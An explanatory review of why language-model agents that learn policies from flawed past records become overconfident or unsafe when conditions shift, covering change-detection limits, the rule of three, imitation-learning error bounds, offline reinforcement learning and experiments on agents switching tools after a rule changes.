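# Overconfident and unsafe decisions by language-model agents when conditions change

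## What the problem is and the terms it needs

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads observations, chooses an action and sees the result. Suppose such an agent manages the money of a consumer lender whose borrowers have repaid reliably throughout its records. The agent lends freely and holds almost no cash. Then a recession begins, repayments fall sharply, and the firm is insolvent within a few months. Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, gave eleven models a simulated lending firm to run, and most failures occurred around the time the economy turned.

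Overconfidence and unsafe decisions are separate problems. An agent is overconfident when the belief it states, or shows by the size of a commitment, is stronger than its record justifies. An unsafe decision is an action that breaks a set limit or exposes the system to a loss its owner could not accept. Overconfidence often leads to unsafe decisions, but either can occur alone. An agent may be far too sure of a forecast but have only a hundred dollars to lose. Another may hold no strong view but never check the accounts and let the reserve run out, so a firm's bankruptcy alone does not show that its agent was overconfident.

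### Where an agent's policy comes from

At each step, the program gives the model the latest observation and some earlier history. The model writes out an action, such as a search, a loan approval or an order to sell. The program carries out the action, and the world's response becomes part of the next input. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) calls such programs "observe–act–update systems". It uses the word "agent" only where the model makes at least one decision that alters a process of several steps, so a chatbot answering a single question does not qualify. An agent's policy is the rule by which it turns what it has seen into an action, and a trajectory is a record of observations, actions and outcomes in order.

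An agent can acquire a policy in four ways, and working systems often combine them. One is pre-training on text. A language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and picks up regularities about the world, such as that central banks raise rates when prices climb and that locked doors need keys. A prompt is enough to turn this knowledge into a policy. In the simulated puzzles of *EvoBelief* (2026), an agent that relied on its pre-trained expectations did well where the rules mostly matched them and failed almost completely where one hidden rule did not. In one puzzle, it unlocked a door on step 15 of 24, saw that the door was closed but unlocked, and spent the remaining steps trying to walk through it.

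Imitation learning trains a model on recorded trajectories, such as those of human traders or an older program. Training raises the probability of the recorded action at each step. Because the record contains only the actions taken, the model can't learn from it what other actions would have led to. For example, if the trajectories come from loan officers who never worked through a recession, they include no example of what to do in one.

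Outcome-reward reinforcement learning has the model repeatedly choose its own actions, and makes the actions that led to a rewarded final result more likely. Because the reward depends only on the result, it does not distinguish sound decisions from lucky ones. If every training run takes place in an economic boom, lending out the reserve earns more than keeping it, so training will strengthen the habit of lending it out.

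An agent can also learn a policy from its context (the history, demonstrations and notes in its input) without further training, so its parameters stay fixed. Run and Ding (2026) survey this kind of adaptation in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. They describe many such agents as approximating a reasoner that assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities with every item in the context.

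That works well while conditions stay the same, but after they change, the old evidence still counts. Suppose a lender must judge whether times are calm, when one month in ten is bad, or in crisis, when half are. It starts undecided and sees 30 months, three of them bad, which puts the odds in favour of calm at about 60,000 to 1. If a crisis starts the next month and the lender assumes that its whole history comes from a single regime, it will need roughly 22 months of crisis before the odds are even. A lender that expected a change about every hundred months would need less than half that time.

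Stale context is history or memory in an agent's input that describes an earlier regime and no longer holds. Age alone does not make it stale. Run and Ding point out that an old trajectory becomes useful again when an old regime returns, while a recent success can mislead if the goal has just changed. An agent's own notes can also mislead it. In *FutureSim* (2026), a replay of world events in which agents make and revise forecasts, models began to treat rationales and lessons they had written into memory as settled fact, and then made overconfident mistakes.

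### Data over time, and how it changes

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a share price each minute or a hospital's admissions each day. Spatio-temporal data also record where each measurement was taken, as with traffic speeds from a thousand road sensors. Researchers often represent these speeds as a network in which the sensors are nodes, the roads are links, and the values change with each reading. A jam at one node soon affects its neighbours, so an agent that misjudges one junction may misjudge a whole district.

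Much of the early work on language models and time series concerned forecasting. *A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from there to agents that act on the series. Mistakes by these agents can do more harm than an inaccurate forecast, because a poor action can lose money or cut off a city's power supply. It also changes what the agent will observe next. The amount at risk depends on exposure, the share of resources that gains or loses with the market or system the agent acts on. In finance, the usual measure of the damage is drawdown, the fall in value from a peak to the following low.

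Distribution shift is any difference between the data an agent learned from and the data it encounters in use. The term covers several very different situations. In one, the inputs change. For example, younger people may start applying for loans, while applicants with a given income and history repay as often as before. A lending policy that was right for each type of applicant remains right, provided the training data included enough young applicants to learn from.

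The problem is worse when the link between action and outcome changes. In a recession, approving a loan to the same applicant may be twice as likely to end in default, and nothing in the applicant's file shows the increased risk.

The way past decisions were made can also mislead an agent that learns from them. Suppose a loan officer approved risky applicants only after meeting them in person. The record then shows risky applicants repaying well, but those an agent approves from the file alone will not repay as well. Let x be the file, a the decision and y the repayment. A change in inputs is a change in p(x), while a recession changes p(y | x, a). The rule that generated the recorded decisions is called the behaviour policy, β(a | x). Here it is the loan officer's habits, which also relied on information that was not in the file.

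Run and Ding also distinguish changes by how they unfold and how directly the agent can observe them. A change may be an abrupt switch or a slow drift, and an announced change in the rules is much easier to handle than a hidden one.

A regime shift is a lasting change in the process that produces a series, such as a market turning from calm to crisis. A rare high-impact event is so infrequent that the record holds few or no cases, and so damaging that it determines the long-run result. The two can look identical on the day they happen, but the right responses differ. After a regime shift, the agent should discount its old data and learn from the new. After a one-day crash in an otherwise unchanged market, the old data are still good, and the agent needed a reserve beforehand. Chen and colleagues describe CALM, an anomaly detector built around this distinction. A language model separates passing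 noise from sustained shifts, and only data from sustained shifts are used for retraining.

Faster learning does little to help an agent deal with rare events. If a disaster has a 1-in-200 chance of striking in any given month, about half of all eleven-year records will not include one. An agent that learns only from a record without a disaster has no good way to tell a 1-in-200 risk from no risk.

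### Confidence in words and confidence in stakes

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose that each month for 100 months, the lender's agent gives a 90% probability that cash will stay above $10 million. If cash stays above that level in 90 of those months, the agent is calibrated. If it does so in only 70, the agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Interval coverage is the equivalent measure for ranges, and it is how often the true figure falls inside them. If the agent gives a 90% range for next month's cash, the true figure should fall inside about 90 times in 100. Coverage of 60% means the ranges are too narrow.

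An average of this sort can look good even when the forecasts do badly in the months that matter. Suppose 90 of the 100 months are calm and ten fall in a recession, and the forecast comes true in 88 of the calm months and two of the recession months. The total is 90, so the agent gets a perfect score even though it was right in only one in five recession months.

Calibration concerns what an agent states. What it gains or loses depends on what it commits, and a formula from betting connects the two. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, gives the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long series of bets. In an even-money bet, a stake of a fraction f of one's wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. With a probability p of winning, the mean log growth per bet is

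g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. An agent that believes p = 0.9 stakes 80% of its wealth. If the true p is 0.6, its mean log growth is about −0.29 per bet, compared with +0.02 for the correct stake of 20%. After ten bets with six wins and four losses, the most likely result, the overconfident agent has about 5 cents left of each starting dollar, while an agent making the correct stake has $1.22.

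The overconfident agent's expected wealth grows by 16% per bet, against 4% for the correct stake, because a few very lucky runs end with enormous wealth and raise the mean. Run and Ding give this as a reason to distrust average return as a measure, since a policy can have a high mean return over many hypothetical runs and still do badly on the one run an agent actually experiences.

Overestimating p is also worse than underestimating it by the same amount. If the true p is still 0.6, an agent that believes 0.7 stakes 40% and loses slightly over time, while one that believes 0.5 stakes nothing and breaks even. A gambler therefore has reason to lean towards caution. A lender or a grid operator has no such neutral option, because doing nothing keeps the present exposure in place, which may be large. Abstention means declining to act or handing the decision to a person or a fixed rule, and its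 safety depends on what happens next.

We can also use the rule to infer an agent's belief from its stake. A stake of f in an even-money bet implies a belief of (1 + f)/2, so an agent that states 60% and stakes 80% is acting as if it had stated 90%. This inference holds only if the agent is trying to maximise growth; a reckless stake might equally come from a risk-seeking policy or bad arithmetic.

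There is some direct evidence that language models' actions do not always follow their beliefs. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed models in grid worlds described in text. They estimated the models' beliefs from both their reports and their internal representations, and tracked which action each model favoured as it reasoned. Reported uncertainty fell as a model approached its decision, but individual changes in belief did not consistently explain changes in the favoured action. A good calibration score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will handle money.

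### The warning about flawed records

According to section 7.6 of a survey of large models for time series and spatio-temporal data, first released in October 2023, agents whose policies come from noisy, biased or manipulated trajectories may make overconfident or unsafe decisions when the data shift or a rare high-impact event occurs. For the lender, noise would be defaults that a clerk entered under the wrong date. Bias could be a record that covers only the applicants whom earlier officers approved, and manipulation could be false repayments inserted to make a class of loans look safe.

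According to section 7.6 of the 2023 text, which covered models in general, noisy or adversarial examples in fine-tuning data could leave a model vulnerable, and a model might give unreliable output when conditions shifted suddenly if its training had included nothing similar. A later revision added the warning about agents, proposing it as a direction for research without reporting an experiment.

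As a hypothesis, the warning depends on several steps, any of which might fail. The flaw in the record has to affect the policy. The agent then has to miss the change in conditions, or notice it and carry on regardless, and commit too much as a result. An agent might instead notice the change quickly, or be so timid that its mistaken beliefs do little harm. Or it might fail through inattention alone, in which case better calibration would not have prevented the failure.

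Evidence on these links comes from mathematical results about learning from fixed records, laboratory tasks in which a rule changes midway, simulations, live trading accounts, and deliberate attacks on the data. It also comes from backtests, which replay past data and give the agent only what was available at the time of each decision. Backtests can cover real crashes, but if a crash came before the model's training cutoff (the date its training data ends), that data may already include how the crash ended. Many of the tests used models older or smaller than the strongest of December 2026, so the model and date matter when interpreting every result.

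## What theory predicts about policies learned from past records

A lender who sees defaults rise for two months has to decide whether this is bad luck or the start of a recession. Factory inspectors faced the same kind of decision when a machine might have slipped out of adjustment, and statisticians worked out how quickly anyone could reliably detect such a change. Later research on imitation and on learning from fixed data found other ways a policy can go wrong when it learns only from past records.

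### How long it takes to notice a change

Making an alarm respond faster to a change also makes it raise more false alarms. An agent that sells after each bad day will get out of a crash early, but it will also sell hundreds of times when no crash follows. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, treated this tradeoff as a problem of when to stop watching and act, with quality control as the main application. Much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024).

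Take all detectors whose false alarms are at least γ observations apart on average. When γ is very large, the shortest worst-case average delay that any of them can achieve is about

delay ≈ ln γ / D

observations, where D is the information that each observation after the change carries about it. To compute D, let f₀ be the probability density of an observation before the change and f₁ the density after it. The logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how strongly a value x favours "changed" over "unchanged", and D is the average of this logarithm over observations made after the change. Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the bound to the point where a language model starts making things up, explains it as a budget. A detector has to collect ln γ nats of evidence before it sounds, and each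 observation supplies D of them.

For a trading agent, D depends heavily on what has changed. Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation (volatility) of 1%, and their mean falls from +0.05% to −0.10%. This is a fall of 0.15 standard deviations, so D = 0.15²/2 = 0.01125 nats. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, the formula gives a delay of ln(1,000)/0.01125, or about 614 days. If the volatility rises from 1% to 3% instead, D = ½(9 − 1 − ln 9) = 2.9 nats, and the delay is about 2.4 days.

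How CUSUM ("cumulative sum") works helps explain the gap. This detector, published by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, converts each day's return into evidence for or against a change and adds it to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, and signals a change when the total reaches a threshold. When CUSUM is set to detect the fall in the mean, a 1% loss adds 0.15 to the total and a 1% gain subtracts 0.15, so the total rises slowly over months. When it is set to detect the rise in volatility, a single 4% move in either direction adds 6.0.

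The figure of 614 days is too pessimistic, because the simple formula becomes accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives exact formulas for a signal that moves continuously and whose drift changes by a known amount. With a shift of μ standard deviations per day and a threshold of ν, they are

mean time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(e^ν − ν − 1)

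worst-case mean delay = (2/μ²)(ν − 1 + e^(−ν)).

For μ = 0.15 and one false alarm per 1,000 days, the threshold is 2.7 and the delay is about 158 days. An agent that accepts a false alarm every 100 days could cut the delay to 45 days. The estimate of 2.4 days for the rise in volatility is a little too low. A rule that raises an alarm on any daily move larger than 3.29% has one false alarm per 1,000 days and takes 3.7 days on average to detect the change.

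A fully invested agent that waits 158 days at a mean daily return of −0.10% loses about 15% of its money. Better reasoning about the same prices can't shorten the wait much. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes later work proving that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay at any given false-alarm rate. The lender in the earlier example needed 22 months because it gave its old evidence full weight, but the limit on detection delay applies even to an agent that weighs everything correctly.

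Checking prices more often does not improve an estimate of the average return. Returns measured every minute give hundreds of observations a day, but each carries proportionally less information about the average, so the total per day stays the same. Frequent measurement does improve estimates of volatility. An agent that monitors prices constantly can therefore detect turbulence within hours but still take months to detect that a quiet market has become unprofitable.

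Individual detection delays vary widely around the average. Xie and colleagues plot a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 observations later, whereas Moustakides's formula gives a worst-case average delay of more than 200 observations at that threshold. A threshold of 1 would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

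All these figures assume that observations are independent and that the agent knows the exact distribution of the data before and after the change. Real agents know neither distribution exactly. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) extends the bound to cases where "normal" covers a range of possible distributions. The delay then depends on how far the new distribution is from the closest normal one. If the normal mean return could be anything from 0 to +0.05%, the smallest fall the detector must detect is 0.10 points instead of 0.15. When false alarms must be very rare, this makes the delay 2.25 times as long. Market data also violate the independence assumption because turbulent days tend to cluster, so one 4% move is weaker evidence of a lasting change than the calculation implies.

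Extra information can speed up detection. Moustakides also analyses a detector designed for changes that can happen only at certain visible events, such as an earthquake that may have damaged a building or a major piece of financial news. If such events come once every 250 trading days on average, the delay in the example falls from 158 days to about 103. A language-model agent that can read a central bank's announcement may have much more information than prices provide, and the limit for detection from prices alone does not apply to it.

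Until an agent detects that conditions have changed, old data make its estimates wrong and also make them look precise. Suppose an agent averages its last 1,000 daily returns, 100 days after the mean fell from +0.05% to −0.10%. On average its estimate will be +0.035%, with a standard error of 0.03%, so the agent will be overconfident, because the true mean is more than four standard errors away. The last 100 days alone would give about −0.10%, but with a standard error of 0.1% the agent could not be sure that the mean was even negative.

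Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, prove a general form of this for agents that learn a model of a physical system and plan with it. Their bound on the model's error has two parts. One is ordinary statistical uncertainty, which the model's uncertainty estimate includes. The other grows with how much the system drifted over the period the data cover, and the estimate leaves it out. They also tested this on a radio-controlled car whose maximum throttle fell partway through training. Afterwards, a controller that kept all its data could not complete a parking manoeuvre, while one that periodically deleted its data could. These were small controllers, and a language model may handle old data differently.

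Discarding old data is risky for anyone exposed to rare disasters. For example, a record short enough to reflect current conditions in a drifting market will usually contain no crash.

### Disasters that have not happened yet

A strategy earns 1% in a normal month and loses 40% in a crisis month. If each month is a crisis month with probability p, the mean return is 0.01(1 − p) − 0.40p, which is zero when p = 1/41. At that rate, the chance that ten years of monthly data contain no crisis is (40/41)^120, or about 5%.

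An agent that reinvests its gains needs crises to be rarer still. After a 40% loss, it takes more than 51 months of 1% gains to get back to the starting point, so the agent's wealth shrinks in the long run if crises come more often than about one month in 52. At that rate, a ten-year period has about a 10% chance of containing no crisis, so a ten-year backtest without a crisis is weak evidence that the strategy is worth following.

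If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. This limit, known as the rule of three, is the probability at which a record with no events would be only 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read or report that an operation has had no complications. For 120 months without a crisis, the limit is 2.5% a month, slightly above the break-even rate of 2.4%. Even by this generous standard, ten years without a crisis cannot rule out that the strategy loses money.

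The rule of three gives an upper limit on risk, and the best estimate may be far lower. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8%. But doctors already knew that the older agent caused such a reaction in about 0.15% of patients. Starting from a prior belief based on that figure, Winkler and colleagues calculated a risk of 0.022% for the next patient, about one-eightieth of that limit.

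The same approach shows how much the lending or trading agent's conclusion depends on what it believed before it saw the record. Statisticians often express a prior belief as imaginary data added to the real data. The table below does this for the clean decade. Its last column gives the stake under the Kelly rule, where anything above 100% requires borrowing.

| Starting belief | Crisis probability next month | Mean monthly return | Stake with the fastest growth |
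|---|---|---|---|
| None: a crisis never seen cannot happen | 0% | +1.00% | No upper limit |
| Half a crisis in one imaginary month | 0.41% | +0.83% | 208% of wealth |
| One crisis in two imaginary months | 0.82% | +0.66% | 166% of wealth |
| Ten crises in 500 months of similar markets | 1.61% | +0.34% | 85% of wealth |
| Rule-of-three ceiling taken as the estimate | 2.50% | −0.025% | Nothing |

The second and third rows are standard choices for someone who claims to know nothing in advance, yet their stakes differ by a quarter. With a stake of 208%, a single crisis would destroy 83% of the agent's wealth. Winkler and colleagues conclude that supposedly neutral starting beliefs are not neutral when the event has never occurred, and that people should use the outside knowledge they have. A language model has read about many crashes that are not in its own trading record, and this knowledge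 could help it here, provided it affects how much the model stakes.

Using the rule of three's upper limit as a precaution can backfire. Smith, one of the paper's authors, had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a genetic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper limit for the test's false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while a starting belief informed by medical experts put the chance at 5.3%. Assuming a high false-positive rate made the result look less worrying than it was. An agent monitoring a power network could similarly underrate the first alarm from a sensor that had been silent for years.

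The rule also requires independent trials, and months in the same economic expansion are not independent. If recessions occur roughly once per credit cycle and the record covers two cycles without one, the number of independent trials is closer to two than to 120. With two trials, the upper limit on the chance of a recession is 78% per cycle, so the record provides almost no information about the risk.

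### Small imitation errors that build up

An agent trained to copy people can also make mistakes that put it in situations its training data doesn't cover. Suppose an agent learns from loan officers who never let their firm's reserve fall below $5 million, but it approves one loan too many and the reserve drops to $3 million. The training data has no examples of a reserve that low, so the agent's next choice is largely a guess, and a bad guess takes the firm even further from the situations the officers dealt with.

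*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives an upper bound on how much worse an agent can do than the expert it imitates. Let ε be the probability that the agent departs from the expert's action at a step, in the situations that the expert encounters. If a run lasts T steps and the loss at each step is at most 1, the agent's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake can affect.

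The worst case is an agent that never recovers. With ε = 0.001, it loses about 5 steps out of 100 on average, and about 368 out of 1,000. An agent that always recovered after one bad step would lose only 0.1 steps out of 100 and one out of 1,000. The loss therefore depends mostly on whether the agent can recover, which the bound does not measure. A chess player may be unable to recover from a blunder, but a driver who drifts slightly out of lane usually has time to correct.

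Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAGGER, lets the agent act and then asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached. The agent trains on those answers and tries again. DAGGER did better than earlier methods at steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs an expert who can say what to do in every unusual situation the agent reaches, and few lenders have anyone who can do that for a loan book unlike any a sensible officer would build.

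Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation from a fixed record need not get worse as runs get longer. They assume that the set of policies the agent could learn includes the expert's and is not too complex, that the total reward of a run stays within a fixed range, and that the agent trains with logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models.

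Suppose the expert always chooses the same action in the same situation, and the agent chooses among a million candidate policies after seeing 1,000 complete runs. A candidate that departs from the expert at least once in a fraction q of runs will match the whole record with probability (1 − q)^1000, which is less than e^(−1000q). Adding up this probability over the million candidates shows that, with 95% confidence, any policy that matches the whole record departs from the expert in at most ln(1,000,000/0.05)/1000, or 1.7%, of new runs. This bound does not depend on the length of a run. If a run can lose at most R in total, the expected loss is at most 0.017R.

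Both results can be true because they start from different measures of error. The T²ε bound takes the error per step as given. In Foster, Block and Misra's analysis, a longer run also contains more of the expert's decisions to learn from, so the error per step can fall as runs get longer. Their result removes one reason to expect errors to compound in every copied policy. But the simple count above gives no useful guarantee for a large language model, which can represent far more than a million policies.

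Both results compare the agent with the expert under the conditions in which the record was made, so neither covers a recession if the record doesn't include one. When the economy changes, the agent may face unfamiliar situations even if it has made no mistakes.

### Gambles that happened to pay

Some training methods aim to do better than the average recorded decision. One well-known method labels each trajectory with its total return and trains the model to predict the actions given that label. The user then requests a high return, and the model produces the actions that went with high returns in the record. Paster, McIlraith and Ba, in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), showed why this can fail when chance affects the outcome.

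The problem can arise with only two actions. The safe action always earns $1. The gamble earns $10 one time in ten and loses $5 otherwise, so it loses $3.50 on average. A record contains 500 trajectories of each action. About 50 of them earned $10, and all of those were gambles. When the user asks for $10, a model that has learned the record perfectly will choose the gamble every time, even though the safe action earns more on average.

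The trouble comes from reversing a conditional probability. Let a be the action, R the return and β(a) the share of the record in which people chose that action. The model learns

p(a | R) = p(R | a) β(a) / p(R).

Given R = $10, the probability of the gamble is 1, because no other action ever earned $10. To choose well, the agent needs p(R | a), the probability of each return given the action. The gamble earns $10 with a probability of only 0.1. A larger record would not change either probability. A user who asked for $1 would get the safe action, but few users know in advance which returns an agent can achieve reliably.

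A policy trained on past trajectories can be asked to imitate those with high returns. This works in a puzzle whose outcome depends only on the moves, because the best trajectories contain the best actions. In markets, returns also depend on luck, so the most profitable trajectories may not contain the best actions. Fine-tuning a model only on its most profitable trades has the same flaw, and so may giving it a prompt full of winning trades, if the model imitates them. Paster, McIlraith and Ba proposed grouping trajectories by features that do not depend on luck, then asking the policy for a group with a high average return.

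Outcome-reward reinforcement learning can avoid the problem by repetition. If the agent takes the gamble thousands of times and each result is independent, the average reward is −$3.50 and training makes the gamble less likely. But a thousand training runs through the same ten years of historical prices all contain the same winners, so a bet on a share that happened to rise pays in every run. Repetition then makes the agent more likely to place the lucky bet, and its results look consistent.

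### Actions and failures missing from the record

A record may contain too few examples of an action to estimate its value accurately. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value will then tend to choose one whose estimate is too high. Suppose a lender offers ten types of loan, each of which breaks even on average, and profit on individual loans has a standard deviation of $1,000. The record contains 10,000 loans of the main type and only four of each of the other nine. The standard error is $10 for the main type's estimated profit and $500 for each of the others. On average, the highest of those nine estimates is about $740 per loan. The agent therefore switches from the main type, whose profit is well estimated, to one that is predicted to be very profitable but earns nothing on average.

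The error can grow when an agent plans several steps ahead. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate the value Q of taking action a in situation s by a rule of the form

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Here γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. Because the rule takes a maximum at every step, it keeps selecting estimates that are too high and feeds them into the estimates for earlier steps. If each step adds an error of b, the total approaches b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of $7 per step becomes $700.

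An agent that can act and observe the results will correct such a mistake, because it tries the overrated action and gets a worse result than it estimated. An agent that learns only from a fixed record cannot make this correction before deployment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Levine, Kumar, Tucker and Fu, treats this as a central difficulty. In the same year, Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine proposed *Conservative Q-Learning*, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the record does not support.

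Most language-model agents do not calculate Q explicitly, but an agent that writes ten plans, predicts the profit of each and carries out the one with the highest prediction is also taking a maximum over uncertain estimates. If its predictions are noisy, it will tend to pick a plan whose profit it has overestimated. The size of the effect depends on how noisy the predictions are, which neither paper measured for language models.

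Leaving out failures distorts a record in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 funds use the earlier strategy, each with a 1-in-41 chance of a crisis each month. For simplicity, this example assumes that crises hit the funds independently and that a fund closes after its first one. After ten years, about 52 funds are left, and each has earned 1% every month and more than tripled its money. A database of these survivors would contain 6,240 monthly returns and no losses. Applying the rule of three to that database would put the crisis probability below 0.05% a month, about one-fiftieth of the true 2.4%. This estimate would also look more certain than one from a single fund because it is based on much more data.

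If a crisis hits every fund in the same month, either all of them survive or none do. The survivors' records are then misleading in a different way, because the database exists only if the funds were lucky that decade. Adding more funds does not correct this bias.

Selection can make crises look rarer or more common than they are. If one month in 41 is a crisis month, the odds of a crisis are 1 to 40. A record that keeps all of the normal months but only a tenth of the crisis months lowers those odds to 1 to 400, a probability of about 0.25%. Newspapers and books have the opposite tendency, since people write more about crashes than about uneventful months. If crisis months receive ten times as much attention, the odds become 10 to 40, and an agent that took its probabilities from the coverage would estimate a one-in-five chance of a crisis each month. It would refuse a profitable strategy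 and hold far too much cash.

### What the theory leaves open

These results show that the errors can happen, but not how large they are in language models. Lorden's bound, for example, is a limit on the best possible detector. A language model might come close to it, take several times as long, or react to every bad week. Much of the mathematics also concerns agents that learn from numbers in a known form, whereas a language model combines a price history with news, instructions and what it learned in pre-training. According to Run and Ding, the field still lacks a theory of how agents should use finite, stale or conflicting context.

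It is also uncertain whether an agent will be too bold or too cautious. An agent with a low threshold for alarm will sell needlessly, and one that treats the rule-of-three ceiling as its best estimate will turn down good bets. If the few recorded attempts at a sound action went badly, an agent that learns the action's value from them will avoid it, and may never collect the evidence that would change its estimate. An agent could have several of these faults. After a long boom, it might lend out nearly all its reserve, take months to notice the recession, and then refuse good borrowers for years.

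## Experiments on whether models switch when a rule changes

An agent can keep following a rule that has stopped working or abandon one that still works. Researchers can tell these mistakes apart only if they know when the agent should have switched. For most language models they don't, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the training text favoured the familiar action. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* by training small models only on games they generated themselves.

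### A key that stops working

In these text puzzles, obstacles such as a locked chest block the way out of a room. Each obstacle has two tools beside it, such as a key and a hammer, and the agent earns a reward if it gets out within a step limit. In a normal game, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed game, the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from a single failure whether the key failed by chance or the rule has changed.

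Let ν be the share of games in which the lock has changed. After the key has failed k times, the probability of a changed lock is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k),

where 0.2 is the chance that a working key fails. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the odds of a change start at 1 to 19, and each failure multiplies them by five. The probability is therefore 5% before any failure, then 21%, 57% and 87% after one, two and three failures. With one attempt left, the key wins with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π, so the hammer is the better choice once π passes 0.44. An ideal agent tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

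Each training corpus contained 9 million games, and the models had 10.7 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The scripted player had access to the odds and switched with probability π(k), so it chose the hammer 57% of the time after two failures. The models learned these proportions almost exactly. Outcome-reward reinforcement learning then changed the proportions, as the table shows.

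| How often the lock changes | Failures so far | Correct belief that it has changed | Hammer chosen before reinforcement learning | Hammer chosen after it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of games | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% of games | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% of games | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Training moved each of these choices towards the better tool, even though the key works in most games and so the agent had used it in most of the rewarded ones. On a last attempt after two failures, an agent that chose tools in the original proportions would win 47% of the time, the trained agent 52%, and an agent that always chose the hammer 57%. On new puzzles, training closed between 74% and 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

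After training, the models' probabilities also no longer matched the true odds. Training rewarded good choices but not accurate beliefs. Anyone who read the trained model's 77% as its belief that the lock had changed would call the model overconfident, even though its decisions had improved.

### When training never sees the switch succeed

In the first set of games, the scripted player often switched from the key to the hammer at the right moment. The researchers then generated games in which the locks changed just as often, but most players kept trying the key until it had failed four times, when switching was too late to matter. Examples of the right response therefore became rare. After two failures, the player chose the hammer in anywhere from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000, depending on the corpus.

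The model learned to switch from the key to the hammer in 21 of 30 reinforcement-learning runs when 1 in 23 decisions required the switch, but in none of 90 runs when at most 1 in 232 did. In those 90 runs, training lowered the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model almost never tried the hammer, so it almost never earned a reward for using it, while it kept earning rewards for using the key in all the games with normal locks.

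The training method explains where the boundary lies. The model attempts the same puzzle several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. A group can teach the switch only if at least one of its attempts uses the hammer in time and wins. Before training starts, a developer can calculate how many such groups to expect:

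expected successful groups = Σ [1 − (1 − q)^N],

where the sum runs over all groups, N is the number of attempts in a group, and q is the chance that a single attempt at that puzzle switches in time and wins. In these experiments, about one run in ten learned the switch when this number was 10, half did when it was 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80.

Nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of four attempts, but only one of ten did with groups of 256, even though both used 102,400 attempts. The number of successful groups explains this difference, while the number of attempts does not. In groups of four, the attempts cover 25,600 puzzles, about 1,280 of which have a changed lock. In groups of 256, they cover only 400 puzzles, about 20 of which have a changed lock, so a run can expect at most about 20 successful groups, however many successful attempts each contains. When the researchers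 showed each of the 400 puzzles eight times, all ten runs learned to switch.

The count also shows that whether an action is too rare to learn depends on the training budget. For the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers ran 20 more runs with four or eight times the original budget. The count predicted that 15.1 of them would learn it, and 15 did. A switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned. Training longer worked better than starting again. Nine of ten long runs succeeded, but when the researchers divided the same budget into eight fresh starts, only three of ten attempts produced at least one success.

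Learning was also close to all or nothing. In 138 of 210 runs, the agent learned to switch on none of the nine obstacles tested. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on some but not all in 19. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure.

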